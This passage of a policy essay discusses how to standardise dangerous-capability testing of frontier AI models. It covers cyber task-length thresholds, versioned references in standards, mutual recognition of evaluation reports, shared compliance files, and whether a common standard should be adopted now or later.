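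Even so, the calculation shows how far models could advance while a committee writes a standard. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If a committee had started work then, and that length had kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have reached almost 4 hours after 18 months and 54 hours after 36. A committee that took 36 months would have had to set a limit for tasks much longer than the institute's longest, which takes 12 hours.

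On the same trend, models would need about 26 months to go from 16 minutes to 12 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was already completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A test that every leading model passes no longer distinguishes between them, so the committee would have needed a new test as well as a new number.

Dangerous abilities also spread beyond the companies that first develop them. The AI Security Institute found that one open-weight model trailed the cyber frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If a committee began writing a standard in response to a new ability in a closed model, people could probably download an open-weight model with the same ability years before the final vote.

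### What to fix and what to leave open

A threshold that marks a real danger is supposed to trigger duties when models pass it, so their passing it doesn't by itself make it outdated. But testers may have to replace tasks that have become too easy for models, and a score of 5 out of 10 on the new tasks won't mean the same as 5 out of 10 on the old ones. The level of danger can also change while the score stays the same, for example if companies get much better at detecting intruders.

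The documents that are slow to revise should therefore contain the parts of the test that will still apply after the tasks change. An international standard could set out what testers must report and who is qualified to run the test. The institute would keep the tasks and the recommended token limit in a separate document that it could revise within weeks. A public authority would set the acceptable score in its own guidance.

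Standards bodies already connect such documents by reference. ETSI distinguishes between specific references, which apply only to the version cited, and non-specific references, which apply to the latest version, including any amendments. A standard with a non-specific reference to the institute's task list would stay current without another vote. But the institute could then change what companies have to do without asking the countries that voted for the standard. Regulators could limit this power by requiring the institute to give two months' notice of any change and publish its reason.

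The EU's Code also changes too slowly to hold the numbers. Up to two years may pass between reviews, and on the February trend task length would grow about 34-fold in that time. The chairs who led the drafting recommended emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases, but a company could respond to an unwelcome one by withdrawing. Guidance from the AI Office is a better place for a number that may need changing twice a year.

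### Translation tables

A developer that sells its model in several countries faces several sets of rules, and a translation table helps by listing the matching parts side by side. ETSI's security standard contains a short table that matches its five phases to the stages of an AI system's life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989. For example, "secure maintenance" corresponds to operations and monitoring, and "secure end of life" to retirement. The phases are easy to match because both documents divide up the same process.

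Christoph wants CEN-CENELEC to extend this practice by linking its AI standards to their international equivalents, using shared vocabulary where possible and referring by name to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This would take little effort and save companies some work. The NIST reference would be better in an annex than in the main text, because the committee could update the annex when NIST revised its framework.

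Tables are less reliable for comparing what documents demand. Two frameworks may each have a row for cyber tests, even though one requires ten attempts with every available tool and the other requires a single attempt. A company could fill in every row without showing that it had met the stricter rule.

Developers could avoid some translation by starting from the same text. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a public-domain template, available in English, French and Chinese, that covers the Code's main risks. METR warns that no one has reviewed it for legal compliance with the Code. A new developer could save months by adapting it. The largest companies already have their own frameworks, so they have little reason to start again.

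### Accepting another country's test

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a test done under another country's rules as if it had been done under its own. For the network test, the AI Office might accept a British report, and Australia might accept one from the AI Office. Each regulator would have to trust the others' testers, security and independence. One bad test could mislead several governments.

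Christoph proposes that the institutes' network agree on the minimum contents of a test report, which would be easier. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether a report from elsewhere was good enough, without having to accept its conclusion. He asks the AI Office to publish a matching template that covers the model's version, the evaluators' qualifications and access, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the statistics and the known limitations.

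ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, illustrates why the statistics matter with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly but whose likely score on similar questions ranges from 74% to 89%. If one country's limit were 80% and another's 85%, the score alone would appear to put the model above the first limit and below the second. Because the range includes both limits, both regulators would need more testing.

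Canada's institute also distinguishes three audiences for a report. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get more sensitive details, and the developer may need to know every weakness found. A regulator outside the trusted group would have to decide using only the public version. This could leave poorer countries dependent on conclusions they can't check, so they have a strong interest in joining the group.

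The minimum-contents proposal is realistic because governments can agree to it without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. The network's July document doesn't yet set those minimum contents, since it doesn't cover interpreting results or testing agents. ISED warns that very rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A template with a short required part and room for explanation would make both less likely.

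### One file for several regulators

A company could also keep a single file of evidence, with a common core and a short annex for each regulator. Suppose five regulators each require a report that takes 100 working days to prepare, and 70 of those days go into tests and descriptions that are the same in every report. Five separate reports would take 500 days, but a common core and five annexes would take 220. The company could spend some of the time it saved on better tests.

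OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both Californian law and the EU's Code, is a step in this direction. The Code helps a little by letting signatories refer to information they have already given the AI Office, but not to reports they have sent to other governments.

Companies may hesitate to put everything in one file, because evidence their lawyers would willingly show the AI Office in confidence could lead to a lawsuit if it became public in California. Some governments may not want a shared file either. Christoph concedes that countries trying to build their own AI industries may prefer domestic checks, even expensive ones, because these create local expertise. Those countries could still accept the common core and add their own tests.

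### One standard now, or later

Much of the case for a single standard is that it would let people compare models. If each developer chooses its own test, buyers and regulators can't tell which of two models is better at hacking. Developers also repeat work that a common test would let them do once.

A common standard would also make it harder for developers to seek out the laxest rules. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release that way. If even one developer or country is lax enough to allow this, people everywhere can download the weights.

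The first argument for waiting is that the tests are weak. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports growing agreement, across countries that regulate very differently, that today's evaluations fall short and need fixing soon. A standard written now might give weak tests an authority they don't deserve, and it could be hard to remove. When ETSI's security standard became a European one, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standard, even a better one.

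A common test can also spread one mistake to everyone. Even experienced testers have accidents. The AI Security Institute has been investigating an incident during an exercise in which it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. Using different tests reduces the risk of a shared mistake, but it doesn't automatically make the world safer, because it raises the chance that at least one company misses a danger. Suppose five companies have models with the same dangerous skill, and each test has a 10% chance of missing it. If all five use one test, there is a 10% chance that they all miss the skill. If they use five unrelated tests, the chance that they all miss it falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one company misses it and releases its model rises from 10% to 41%.

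Variety therefore helps most when the company that finds a danger warns the others. Each company could also run both the common test and an unrelated one of its own, which would lower the chance that any company missed the skill to about 4%.

The remaining objection is that a standard may contain only what the most reluctant participants will accept. A group of countries can block a strict draft at ISO, and companies can refuse to sign a stricter Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office and the signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. If a common standard let every developer count only the risk its model adds beyond that of rivals' latest models, each release could make the next one look acceptable.

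In most countries a weak standard would do limited damage, because governments could treat it as a minimum and add to it. It would do more harm in the EU, where companies that followed a weak harmonised standard would still get the presumption of conformity. This is a good reason to delay harmonised limits on dangerous abilities, but not to delay a common format for reporting them, because a poor format wastes some time and is fairly easy to correct. A poor limit could legally protect a company that releases a dangerous model, so any limit that enters a standard should expire after a fixed period unless the members vote to renew it.
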